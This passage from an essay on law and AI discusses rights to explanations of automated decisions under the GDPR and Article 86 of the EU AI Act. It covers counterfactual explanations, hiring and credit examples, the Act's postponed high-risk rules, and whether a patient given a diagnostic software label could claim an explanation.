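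The judgment requires a faithful explanation, so a plausible account of principles the agency had not applied would fail. It does not require anyone to understand the whole model. An agency with an opaque model could change the customer's income or address in the input, run the model again and report how the output changed. Huang and Grote discuss this kind of counterfactual explanation, and there is the same risk here that the agency will choose a harmless one.

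The Court tied the explanation to other GDPR rights, which allow people to contest an automated decision and have a human intervene. So the law also requires a responsible person, at least for someone who asks. It requires much less reliability in this context. A credit agency that scored people by their shoe size could give a clear and faithful explanation, although the customer could then easily contest the score.

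Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a related right against organisations that use certain high-risk AI systems. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on such a system's output and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR's rules on automated decisions, this right also covers decisions that a human took a real part in making.

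It requires somebody in the organisation to explain the decision, but it does not clearly require them to explain the output. An employer might satisfy it by saying that a program ranked the applicants, a manager interviewed the top ten, and this applicant came fortieth because the program gave her a low score for experience. She would know whom to complain to and what to complain about, but perhaps not why the program scored her experience so low.

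Under the Act, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. But in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed that the rules for the high-risk systems it covers would not apply until 2 December 2027. The postponed chapter includes the article that defines which systems are high-risk, but not Article 86 itself, so it is debatable how much anyone can use the right before then.

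The nodule patient would probably not have this right even then. Article 86 covers systems on a particular list, which includes programs for hiring, credit scoring and emergency triage. Diagnostic software usually counts as high-risk because it is a medical device, and Article 86 does not cover systems classified that way. The GDPR may not help her either if her doctor weighs the label properly before deciding, because the decision is then not solely automated. But in an earlier case about credit scores, the Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if whoever receives it relies heavily on it. The patient's claim to an explanation is therefore stronger the more her doctor relies on the label.
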